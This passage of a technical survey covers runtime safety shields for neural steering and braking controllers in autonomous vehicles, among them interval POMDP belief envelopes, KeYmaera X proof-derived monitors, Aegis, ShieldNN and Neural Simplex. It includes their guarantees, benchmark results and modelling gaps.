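In *Interval POMDP Shielding for Imperfect-Perception Agents*, Scarbro and Mangal (2026) avoid the problem with steering by estimating a separate error rate for each state. In the lane example, the rates of 2% and 30% stay the same however much time the car spends near the edge. A partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP) models a system whose state changes with known probabilities but which the controller observes only imperfectly. In an interval POMDP, the observation probabilities are known only to within a range.

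For every true state s and network output o, the shield needs Z(o | s), the probability that the network outputs o when the vehicle is in s. Counts of the network's outputs in each state give a confidence interval for this probability. In the TaxiNet data, the network correctly classified 1,017 of the 1,972 images with a right-pointing heading, so the 95% interval for that probability is about 49% to 54%. In the 398 images taken from the far left, the network never placed the vehicle right of the centreline, but the interval for that error still extends to 0.9%.

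While the vehicle moves, the shield keeps a belief, which is a probability for each possible state. After each command, it uses the motion model to predict a new probability y(s) for every state. When the next output o arrives, it updates the prediction by Bayes' rule:

b(s) = y(s) Z(o | s) / (sum of y(s′) Z(o | s′) over all states s′)

Because Z is known only to within a range, many beliefs are possible. The exact set of possible beliefs soon becomes too complicated to store, so the shield keeps upper and lower limits on the probability of each state and updates them by linear programming. Every possible belief lies within these limits.

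A two-state example from the paper shows how this helps in the stuck state described earlier. Suppose the car is in either (1, 1) or (−1, −1), and the predicted probability of (1, 1) is between 0.4 and 0.6. The network outputs "left". It does so 70–90% of the time when the car is in (1, 1), and 20–40% of the time when the car is in (−1, −1). The lowest possible probability of (1, 1) is now

0.4 × 0.7 / (0.4 × 0.7 + 0.6 × 0.4) = 0.54

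and the highest is 0.87. Steering right is safe only in (1, 1). The shield allows a command if, under the worst belief in the envelope, the probability that the command is safe is at least a threshold β. With β = 0.5, it allows steering right. With β = 0.9, the car is still stuck, but further readings can help. If the car stayed where it was, five "left" outputs in a row would raise the lower limit above 0.9.

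The motion model can also determine the car's state. If the car was certainly in (0, 1) one step earlier and held its heading, it must now be in (1, 1), whatever the network outputs. The conformal shield uses only the latest image, so it cannot determine the state this way.

The calculation treats the network's mistakes in successive images as independent given the state. If one shadow causes the same mistake in five images in a row, the shield counts it as five pieces of evidence instead of one. The envelope lets the error rates vary from step to step within their intervals, but it does not account for persistent mistakes.

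### What "with high probability over the training data" covers

The theorem of Scarbro and Mangal contains two probabilities. With a confidence of, say, 95% over the training data, the vehicle stays in the safe set for H steps with probability at least

(βγ)ᴴ

where γ is the lowest probability that a command which is safe in the true state keeps the vehicle in the safe set. As before, the vehicle has to start in the safe set and issue only commands that the shield allows.

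The 95% refers to the sample of images. If engineers collected many data sets in the same way and built a shield from each, at least 95% of those shields would satisfy the formula. The others would come from samples whose intervals missed a true error rate, and the theorem gives no guarantee for them. Driving further with one of these shields does not correct its intervals. All the intervals must also contain their true error rates at the same time. With 16 states and 16 outputs there are 256 intervals, so each may fail with a probability of only about 0.02%.

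The second probability, which concerns the drive itself, falls quickly as the number of steps grows. Even when γ = 1, a threshold of β = 0.95 guarantees a probability of only 36% over 20 steps. Guaranteeing 99% over 1,000 steps would require β = 0.99999, and the shield would then block almost every command unless the network were nearly perfect.

### Results on TaxiNet

For their TaxiNet study, Scarbro and colleagues replaced the aircraft with a small wheeled robot in a simulator. They collected 5,500 images and used 15% of them for calibration. The model had 15 states and three commands, and each command took effect as intended 90% of the time. They then used a model checker to calculate the probabilities of failing and of getting stuck for runs of up to 30 steps.

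The conformal shield generally failed less often than an ordinary shield that used only the network's single best estimate. At 95% confidence, it also completed more runs. At 99% and 99.5%, the predicted sets grew, and the conformal shield got stuck much more often and could complete fewer runs than the ordinary one. The values of λ ranged from 0.1 to 0.3, so even with perfect perception, the upper bound on the probability of failure over 30 steps would be at least 96%.

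Scarbro and Mangal compared five shields on the original TaxiNet error counts, with 200 simulated runs of 20 steps for each shield. The table gives the results at the setting with the fewest failures. A failure means the aircraft exceeded its offset or heading limit.

| Shield | Failed | Stuck | Completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Belief envelope | 25.5% | 21.5% | 53% |
| Sample of possible beliefs | 26.5% | 26.5% | 47% |
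| Single belief from average error rates | 35.5% | 15.5% | 49% |
| Latest output only | 8.5% | 91.5% | 0% |
| Possible states without probabilities | 9% | 91% | 0% |

The last row is an earlier shield by Carr and colleagues, which tracks which states are possible but ignores how likely they are. On TaxiNet, nearly every state remained possible, so it blocked almost every action. The envelope had the best balance between failing and getting stuck. When the researchers chose the error rates within the intervals to cause as many failures as possible, the envelope failed in 27% of runs and got stuck in 34.5%.

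The envelope is not best by every measure. With a lower threshold, the single-belief shield completed 63% of runs and got stuck in only 1%, but it failed in 36%. The better choice for a car depends on how safely that car can handle being stuck. The table does not include the controller without a shield, so it can be used to compare the shields but not to measure how much they help.

A second comparison included the conformal shield and used the error data from the wheeled robot, so its figures are not comparable with those above.

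| Shield | Failed | Stuck | Completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conformal, 99.5% confidence | 12.5% | 85.5% | 2% |
| Conformal, 95% confidence | 75% | 0% | 25% |
| Belief envelope | 32% | 46% | 22% |
| Single belief | 47% | 15% | 38% |

The conformal shield either got stuck or failed in most runs, depending on the confidence level. The shields that used past images did better between these extremes, but a failure rate of 25% or more in 20 steps is far too high for any vehicle. The perception network causes much of the problem, because no shield can recover information missing from the network's estimates.

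### Limits of scale

The envelope took 83 milliseconds per step for TaxiNet's 16 states on a server processor, more than the 50 milliseconds available at 20 commands per second. The single-belief shield took about 9 microseconds and the sampling shield 21 milliseconds, but neither has the envelope's guarantee. The envelope was impractical even for a pole-balancing task with 82 states and a navigation task with 344. On the pole-balancing task, the simpler shields all completed at least 97% of runs, because a single observation nearly identified the state.

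TaxiNet's offset ranges are also very coarse. Its five ranges cover 16 m, so they average 3.2 m wide, almost the width of a car lane. With the 34,000-cell lane grid from the section on safety games, each step would require at least 68,000 linear programs, each with well over 100,000 variables. At 300 labelled images per cell, that grid would also need about ten million images. Checking commands with the conformal shield takes much less computation, because it only has to compare the lists of safe commands for the states in the set.

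### Weather that is not in the data

Separate error rates for each state solve the problem of steering but not of new weather, which changes the rates themselves, sometimes greatly. Fremont and colleagues tested TaxiNet in about 4,000 simulated runs at different times of day, with varying cloud and rain. The aircraft had to get within 1.5 m of the centreline in ten seconds and stay there. It succeeded in 55% of runs and left the runway in 9%. It did badly in the early morning and, under a clear sky, at certain times in the afternoon. The aircraft's own shadow caused the afternoon failures, which disappeared when the researchers switched off shadows in the simulator.

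When the researchers reran the failed tests with the true position instead of the network's estimate, every run succeeded. Retraining on more varied images raised the success rate to 82%. In *Enhancing Safety and Robustness of Vision-Based Controllers via Reachability Analysis* (2024), a TaxiNet network steered the aircraft off the runway in the morning from a starting point that was safe at night. The difference arose because a runway marking that misled the network was hard to see in the dark. From another starting point, the aircraft left the runway at night but not in the morning.

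Ghalan, Rodgers and Asher (2026), in *Testing Between the Test Cases*, trained end-to-end steering networks for two simulated roads. Networks trained only in clear conditions kept the car in its lane in those conditions, but let it leave the lane at night and in low sun on both roads, and in fog on one. Networks trained on all four conditions kept the car in its lane in every test.

Data from clear days and dense fog may miss the worst case between them. Ghalan and colleagues blended clear and foggy images from the same camera positions and calculated the average steering error that the fog caused. On one road, this error was 69% of the permitted amount in full fog but 101% at about two-fifths of full strength. Their verification method covers every blend between two recorded conditions, but it does not cover rain, and a blend of two images only approximates real light fog.

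For an interval shield, engineers could measure the error rates in each kind of weather and make every interval wide enough to cover them all. Since the envelope already allows the rates to vary within their intervals at each step, the guarantee would hold as the weather changed between the measured conditions. However, the wider intervals would create more stuck states. Collecting more data only on clear days would narrow the intervals, leaving less room for the higher error rates of a foggy day.

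The shield's calculated probabilities may be wrong in weather for which there is no perception-error data, and the calculation would not show it. A separate check on the network can catch some errors. On images that passed Păsăreanu and colleagues' check, accuracy rose from 70% to 76% for headings and from 62% to 66% for offsets. But these figures come from the same collection of images as the error counts, and the analysis assumes that the distribution of images does not change.

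## What form does the shield take in software, and how is it proved correct?

The earlier sections define the safe sets and steering limits mathematically. A proof about this mathematics protects a car only if it also covers the behavior of the software that implements it. Researchers have built shields in four main forms.

| Form | What the proof establishes | Model behind the proof | What runs in the car |
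|---|---|---|---|
| Monitor derived from a proof | Commands that pass keep the vehicle safe, however long the drive | Equations of motion that engineers write down | A set of inequalities and a fallback action |
| Short program | The program's own control law is safe from every permitted starting state | Usually linear equations fitted to the system | A control law and a test for when to use it |
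| Small neural network | The network always outputs a safe steering angle | The kinematic bicycle model near a round obstacle | A network whose parameters come from a calculation |
| Switch to a backup controller | The backup can keep the vehicle safe from every state in which it takes over | The model used to design the backup | Both controllers and a module that chooses between them |

### A monitor derived from a proof

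Differential dynamic logic (dL) is a language for stating and proving facts about programs that control moving things. A dL model combines ordinary program steps, such as setting a variable or testing a condition, with differential equations for the motion. The formula [α]P means that P is true after every possible run of the program α. The theorem prover KeYmaera X checks each step of a dL proof. Its trusted core has only about 2,000 lines of code, and researchers have formally verified it.

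Prebet, Teuber and Platzer (2025), in *Verification of Autonomous Neural Car Control with KeYmaera X*, explain the method with a very simple car, which also works as a lane example. Let p be the car's distance from the lane line. Suppose the controller can set the sideways speed v directly, with positive values pointing away from the line, and chooses a new v at least every T seconds. The model repeats two steps:

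1. Choose any v for which p + T v > 0.
2. Let p change at the rate v for at most T seconds.

Under the theorem, if p starts positive, it stays positive however often these steps repeat. To prove this, it is enough to show that any round starting with p > 0 also ends with p > 0. The theorem therefore holds for a drive of any length, whereas most methods that compute reachable states stop after a fixed time. It also holds for every controller that obeys step 1, so the proof doesn't need to include the neural network.

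A tool called ModelPlex turns the controller's part of the model into a check that a computer can run on real values. The main condition is again p + T v > 0. If the car is 2 cm from the line and T is 0.05 seconds, the check accepts a drift of 0.3 m/s towards the line and rejects one of 0.5 m/s. When the check fails, a fallback controller supplies the command. ModelPlex derives the check from the model by logical steps, which removes the risk that a programmer translates the model wrongly.

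Kopylov, Mitsch and colleagues applied the method to steering in *Formally Verified Safety Net for Waypoint Navigation Neural Network Controllers*. Their network had to drive a US Army off-road vehicle to a waypoint, arriving with a given heading and without exceeding a given speed. As in lane keeping, position and heading both mattered, but the vehicle could take any route between waypoints as long as it did not turn back.

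Describing the vehicle by its position and velocity produced formulas too large to work with. The researchers used two other points instead, the centres of the tightest circles the vehicle can drive to the left and to the right. The safe set then splits into short conditions that involve only two coordinates each. They proved two theorems about it:

- A safe command keeps the vehicle in the safe set for as long as the command lasts.
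- In every safe state short of the waypoint, some steering command within the vehicle's limits is safe for at least a short time.

A shield needs both, because the vehicle must never run out of safe commands.

The proof took several person-months and was at least four times as large as an earlier waypoint proof by some of the same people. The team had to redo part of it because their first safe set, though correct, excluded too many of the waypoints that the vehicle's route planner produced.

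The model used in the proof treats the vehicle as a point that steers instantly on flat ground. The monitor worked in a simulation based on a simple bicycle model, but the real vehicle's controls were slower and less accurate than the simulated ones. The team retrained the network on a much better model of the vehicle, which is a routine step. They could not adapt the monitor as easily, because its proof still assumed the point vehicle, and redoing a proof for a new model can take months. They describe the monitor as not yet applicable to the real vehicle.

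*Verifying Autoware Controller Node by Combining Model Verification and Runtime Monitoring* (2026) extends the approach to the controller component of Autoware, a widely used open-source self-driving system.

### The highway case study

The organisers of the 2025 ABZ conference set a shared task with a written specification, a driving simulator called highway-env and several trained networks. Prebet and colleagues used it to prove that two cars in one straight lane never collide. Their network chooses only whether to brake, hold its speed or accelerate. The theorem does not include steering angle, offset or heading, so it is evidence about how to shield a neural network with a proof, but not about lane keeping.

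Suppose the network's car is behind. If both cars brake, it must come to rest before it reaches the car in front:

x_e + v_e² / 2B_min + L < x_o + v_o² / 2B_max

Here x_e and v_e are the position and speed of the network's car, x_o and v_o are the position and speed of the car in front, and L is the length of a car. B_min is the deceleration the network's car can always achieve, and B_max is the hardest the car in front can brake. If both travel at 20 m/s, with B_min = 4 m/s² and B_max = 5 m/s², the network's car needs 50 m to stop and the car in front needs 40 m, so the gap between them must exceed 10 m. If the network's car holds its speed for another second before braking, it needs a further 20 m.

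The monitor always lets the network brake, and lets it hold its speed or accelerate only if the car could still stop in time after the next decision. The result holds indefinitely, even if the reaction time and the braking force vary within their limits. KeYmaera X takes about 15 seconds to check the finished main proof for the car behind. A steering version would need a similar proof about sideways drift.

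Prebet and colleagues tested two responses to an unsafe choice. One brakes whenever the monitor rejects the network's action, and the other picks the safe action the network ranks highest. They ran 1,000 simulations of each, in ordinary traffic and with a front car that brakes as hard as it can. The paper gives the results for the hard-braking front car, and their conference slides add those for ordinary traffic. Reward is the simulator's score for good driving.

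| Traffic | Network alone | Braking as fallback | Highest-ranked safe action |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0% crashed, reward 17.6 | 0% crashed, reward 16.7 | 0% crashed, reward 17.6 |
| Hard-braking front car | 99.6% crashed, reward 5.4 | 0% crashed, reward 16.5 | 0% crashed, reward 16.5 |

Without a shield, the network looked perfectly safe in ordinary traffic. The researchers then ran a verification tool for 3.6 hours and found 14,917 regions of inputs where the network's choice broke the safety condition. Simulations started from those regions produced 538 crashes in ordinary traffic, and braking would have prevented all of them.

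A second network, trained in traffic that often braked hard, had no crashes in 1,000 test runs with a hard-braking front car. The tool still found 11,059 unsafe regions, which led to thousands of simulated crashes. Retraining had improved the test results without making the network safe, which is a good reason to keep the shield.

### A gap between the model and the simulator

The case study also showed how easily the system tested can differ from the system in the proof. In the simulator's original set-up, "brake" lowered a target speed, so a car travelling at 10 m/s would speed up if braking lowered its target from 20 m/s to 15 m/s. The proof assumes that braking slows the car, so the researchers had to change the set-up and train new networks.

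Other differences were harder to notice. The simulated traffic rarely braked hard, so the first network had little chance to learn about it. In 181 of the second network's crashes in ordinary traffic, braking would not have prevented the crash, though the theorem rules this out. The simulator's coarse time steps caused these crashes, which disappeared with finer steps.

Prebet and colleagues wanted the shield that picks the highest-ranked safe action to check that the surroundings behaved as modelled. The simulator departed from the model so often that this would have disabled the shield in most states, so they reduced the check to its most critical parts. They also had to widen the permitted range of speeds because the simulator sometimes produced speeds outside it.

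The researchers tested their own Python versions of the monitors. A tool called VeriPhy can generate monitor code with a proof that extends down to the computer's arithmetic, but the Python versions lack that guarantee. The theorem therefore covers only the formula, so the code has to be checked by ordinary testing.

### Checking the rules without the motion

Bombarda, Bonfanti and colleagues built a different shield for the same case study, described in *Safety enforcement for autonomous driving on a simulated highway using Asmeta models@run.time*. It consists of a few rules in Asmeta, a toolset for modelling systems as abstract state machines. One rule makes the car brake when the gap falls below the safe following distance given by a standard formula. Another makes it accelerate when the gap is much larger than that.

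The Asmeta proof uses a model checker, a program that tests whether a statement holds in every state a model can reach. The checker proved, for example, that whenever the gap is too small, the next output is "slower". It did not prove that slowing down prevents a collision, which depends on the distance formula and on how the cars move. The KeYmaera X proof includes both. The Asmeta proof is easier to produce and would catch a mistake in the rules, but not an error in the distance formula.

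The networks crashed in 210 of 400 runs without the rules and in 1 of 800 runs with them. The organisers had trained some of the networks to cause collisions, and these accounted for 200 of the 210 crashes. The one crash with the rules happened because the simulator reports only the four nearest vehicles ahead, so the shield did not detect the car in its own lane until too late.

A shield that is not permissive can make the car much slower. Under the most cautious rule, which always assumes the worst case, the car covered 80 m in 100 seconds with one network, compared with 970 m without a shield. The shields changed between 15% and 63% of the networks' actions. Running the rules took up to about 30 milliseconds per decision because a separate server executes the Asmeta model. That was acceptable at one or two decisions per second but would use more than half of the time available to a controller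 that issues 20 commands per second.

### A short program

A programmatic shield is a few lines of code that a synthesis tool writes. In *An Inductive Synthesis Framework for Verifiable Reinforcement Learning*, Zhu, Magill and colleagues (2019) search for a simple control program together with an invariant, a condition that stays true at every step and so proves the program safe. The resulting shield predicts the state that the network's command would lead to, then evaluates at that state a polynomial that is positive outside the region proven safe. If the result is positive, the shield outputs the command of a simple linear control law instead.

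The polynomials have degree four and take time and memory to evaluate. Aegis, the tool of Shi and colleagues, replaces them with one comparison. For a pendulum with angle η and angular velocity ω, its whole shield is

K = −1.913 η + 0.989 ω

if |c − K| > 0.22, output K; otherwise, output c

where c is the network's command and K is the command of the linear law. Aegis finds these numbers in four steps:

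1. It changes each state variable and the command slightly, measures how the system responds, and fits linear equations to the result.
2. It computes a first control law with a standard method that weighs deviations from the desired state against control effort.
3. It computes the set of starting states from which this law never breaks the safety rule. If a permitted starting state is missing, it adjusts the law using that state as a counterexample and checks again.
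4. It tunes the threshold by running the network and the law together in simulation, penalising safety violations and unnecessary interventions.

Two of the eight benchmarks resemble lane keeping. A car drives at constant speed and has to stay within 2.0 m of the centreline in one version and 1.5 m in the other, with a heading error below 90°. The network receives the car's distance from the centreline and its heading, not camera images. Without a shield, it broke these limits in 35 of 1,000 runs in the 2.0 m version and 60 of 1,000 in the 1.5 m version. Both kinds of shield reduced the violations to zero. The table gives their other results, with interventions counted over 1,000 runs of 5,000 steps each.

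| | 2.0 m, Zhu and colleagues | 2.0 m, Aegis | 1.5 m, Zhu and colleagues | 1.5 m, Aegis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Interventions | 147 | 127 | 292 | 139 |
| Added running time | 2.45 s | 1.82 s | 3.48 s | 1.04 s |
| Added memory | 3.13 MB | 0.57 MB | 4.76 MB | 0.55 MB |
| Time to compute the shield | 281 s | 43 s | 226 s | 46 s |

Aegis was very permissive, intervening in fewer than one step in 35,000. But the safety rule is much looser than a real lane requires. At an offset of 1.5 m, the test car from the earlier sections would be 65 cm over the line of a 3.5 m lane, even if it were parallel to the lane.

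Aegis is faster than the older shield, but it proves only that the linear law is safe if it controls the car all the time. When the shield is running, the network controls the car whenever its command is within the threshold of the law's, and the proof does not cover those commands. Near the edge of the safe set, a command can be close to a safe one and still be unsafe. The results do not show this risk. The older shield is slower because it checks the state each command would lead to.

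When Shi and colleagues replaced the tuned threshold with random ones, an average of 117 runs in 1,000 were unsafe across the eight benchmarks, compared with 79 for the networks without a shield. A badly tuned shield can therefore be worse than none, and only simulation distinguishes good thresholds from bad ones. One way to provide a proof instead would be to treat the permitted difference as a disturbance, like the crosswind in the 25-state lane, and show that the linear law is safe against it.

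A shield can also remove much of a network's advantage over a linear law. On average, the networks alone took 13.3 steps to bring the system to a steady state, the linear laws alone took 25.1, and networks with an Aegis shield took 23.6.

### A small neural network

*ShieldNN* (Ferlez, Elnaggar and colleagues, 2020) builds the shield itself as a neural network. An algorithm calculates the network's parameters from the bicycle model and a barrier function, instead of learning them from examples, so that every output provably lies within the safe steering angles.

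They built ShieldNN to keep a car away from a round obstacle, not to keep it in a lane. The state is the distance r to the obstacle's centre and the angle ξ between the car's direction and the direction directly away from the obstacle. The barrier function is

h = (σ cos(ξ/2) + 1 − σ) / r̄ − 1/r

where r̄ is the smallest distance permitted and σ, between 0 and 1, sets how much extra room the car needs when it points at the obstacle. With r̄ = 4 m and σ = 0.48, the values in the experiments, the edge of the safe set is 4 m from the obstacle for a car pointing directly away, about 4.7 m for one driving past it and 7.7 m for one heading straight for it.

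The construction begins by checking that every state in the safe set has a safe steering angle within the car's mechanical limit. Ferlez and colleagues prove that, for the same ξ, any angle that is safe on the edge of the set is also safe further out. They also show that the safe angles on the edge do not depend on speed. The algorithm therefore only has to examine ξ and verify that the safe angles always form an interval.

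The lower limit, plotted against ξ, is an arch-shaped curve. The algorithm covers the curve with connected straight lines that touch it from above. A network of simple units can reproduce these lines exactly, and because they never fall below the curve, the network's limit is at least as strict as the true one. The upper limit is a mirror image of the lower one. The shield passes any command between the two limits and moves any other command to the nearer limit.

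Unlike the ellipse filter, this shield accounts for the steering limit. But the limit in the tests was 45°, and steering that far at their top speed of 45 km/h would give the bicycle model a sideways acceleration of more than three times gravity. The shield's formula also depends on the angle ξ but not on the distance to the obstacle, so it restricts steering as strictly far from the obstacle as at the edge of the safe set.

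The researchers trained three networks to drive a curved road in the CARLA simulator and tested each in 200 runs, with pedestrians standing in the road.

| How the network was trained | Collisions without the shield | Collisions with the shield |
|---|---|---|
| No obstacles, no shield | 99.5% | 0.5% |
| Obstacles, no shield | 8.5% | 0% |
| Obstacles and shield | 44% | 0% |

They attribute the few collisions that remained with a shield to differences between the bicycle model and CARLA's simulated car. The shield also had a side effect that matters more for lane keeping. By the end of training, the network trained with the shield hit the kerb in 30% of runs, compared with 8% for the one trained with obstacles but no shield. The shield steered the car away from pedestrians and towards the side of the road, which its safety rule did not cover. A proof for one rule does not cover the others,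 so a car with both an obstacle shield and a lane shield needs a proof that the two never issue opposite commands.

### A switch to a backup controller

The remaining form is the Simplex architecture from the first section. *Neural Simplex Architecture*, by Phan, Grosu and colleagues, adapts it to neural controllers. The proof concerns the recoverable region, the set of states from which the backup controller can keep the system safe. A decision module switches to the backup if the network's command would take the system out of this region within one time step.

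In the original Simplex design, the backup stays in control permanently once it takes over. That is reasonable after a software fault, but a lane-keeping network might make one mistake in a patch of glare and steer well again a second later. Phan and colleagues propose two rules for handing control back. The module can simulate the network several steps ahead and return control if none of the network's commands would trigger another switch, or it can wait until the system is a set distance inside the boundary at which it would switch again. Both rules prevent rapid switching back and forth, and neither affects safety because the module still checks every command.

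Suppose the car is in state (1, 1) of the 25-state lane without wind, left of centre and drifting left, and a faulty network always steers left. The module rejects the command and the backup steers right twice, which takes the car to (2, −1), at the left edge but pointing right. Every command is safe there, so a shield that checks each command separately would let the network steer again, and two steps later the car would be back in (1, 1). A module that simulated three of the network's commands would find the third one unsafe and leave the backup in control.

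Simulating a single path is enough only if the model determines the next state exactly. If there is wind or the position is uncertain, the module has to account for every state the system could reach. Tools such as POLAR-Express do this for neural controllers by bounding the network's outputs and the resulting motion. The calculation needs the network's parameters and has to finish before the next command is due. For an end-to-end network, it would also need a model of the camera images.

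While the backup is in control, Phan and colleagues also retrain the network on the commands it would have given. In pendulum tests without the backup, networks trained only on the safe replacement for each rejected command issued an unrecoverable command in all 1,000 runs, while networks penalized for each rejected command issued none.

When a shield prevents the consequences of a network's mistakes during training, the training does little to reduce those mistakes. This helps explain the ShieldNN results, where the network trained with a shield hit far more obstacles once the shield was off. Training with the shield on is therefore safest if the shield stays on permanently or the training penalises each correction the shield makes. Phan and colleagues tested their architecture on a rover among obstacles and on an artificial pancreas, but not on lane keeping.

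A backup without a recoverable region guarantees much less than one with it, though the two can look very similar. Permissibility shields, which their designers tested on lane keeping in 2024, reverse the sign of a rejected steering command. This often helps, because a car about to leave its lane on the left usually needs to steer right. But the size of the correction depends on the size of the rejected command, not on where the car is.

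The car in the section on safety filters is travelling at 8 m/s, 0.4 m left of centre and pointing 2.9° to the left. If the network keeps commanding 0.1° to the left, the reversed command is 0.1° to the right. The car would need about ten seconds to straighten up, but its front corner crosses the line after about three-quarters of a second. If the network commands straight ahead, reversing the sign changes nothing. To guarantee safety, the designers would have to show that some set of states is forward invariant under the reversed commands, and these examples show that it could not include this state.

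### What the proofs leave out

All four kinds of proof assume that the starting state, such as the car's offset, heading and speed, is correct. In the run that ended in a crash, the Asmeta rules behaved as their designers had proved they would, but they had no information about the car in front.

ModelPlex can partly check this assumption at run time by generating a second monitor, which compares the measured motion with the model. At 20 m/s, with the wheels 1° to the left, the test car should turn by about 0.36° in a twentieth of a second. If it turns by only 0.2°, the tyres may be slipping or the steering may be responding late, and the model no longer fits. But if a perception network places the lane centre 0.8 m too far left in every image, the estimated offset still changes exactly as the model predicts, so the monitor would not detect the error. Detecting it requires independent evidence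 about the lane, such as the certificates described earlier.

The proofs for the waypoint monitor and for ShieldNN also assume that the wheels reach any permitted angle instantly, and neither model includes tyre slip. Engineers can account for some of this error by proving a result for a range of values, as Prebet and colleagues do for braking force and reaction time. A steering proof could let tyre grip and steering lag vary in the same way, but a wider range leaves a smaller safe set, and engineers would still have to measure the range on real cars and roads.

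If the monitor finds that the model no longer fits, the car needs a fallback. The usual fallback is the verified controller, but its proof depends on the same model.
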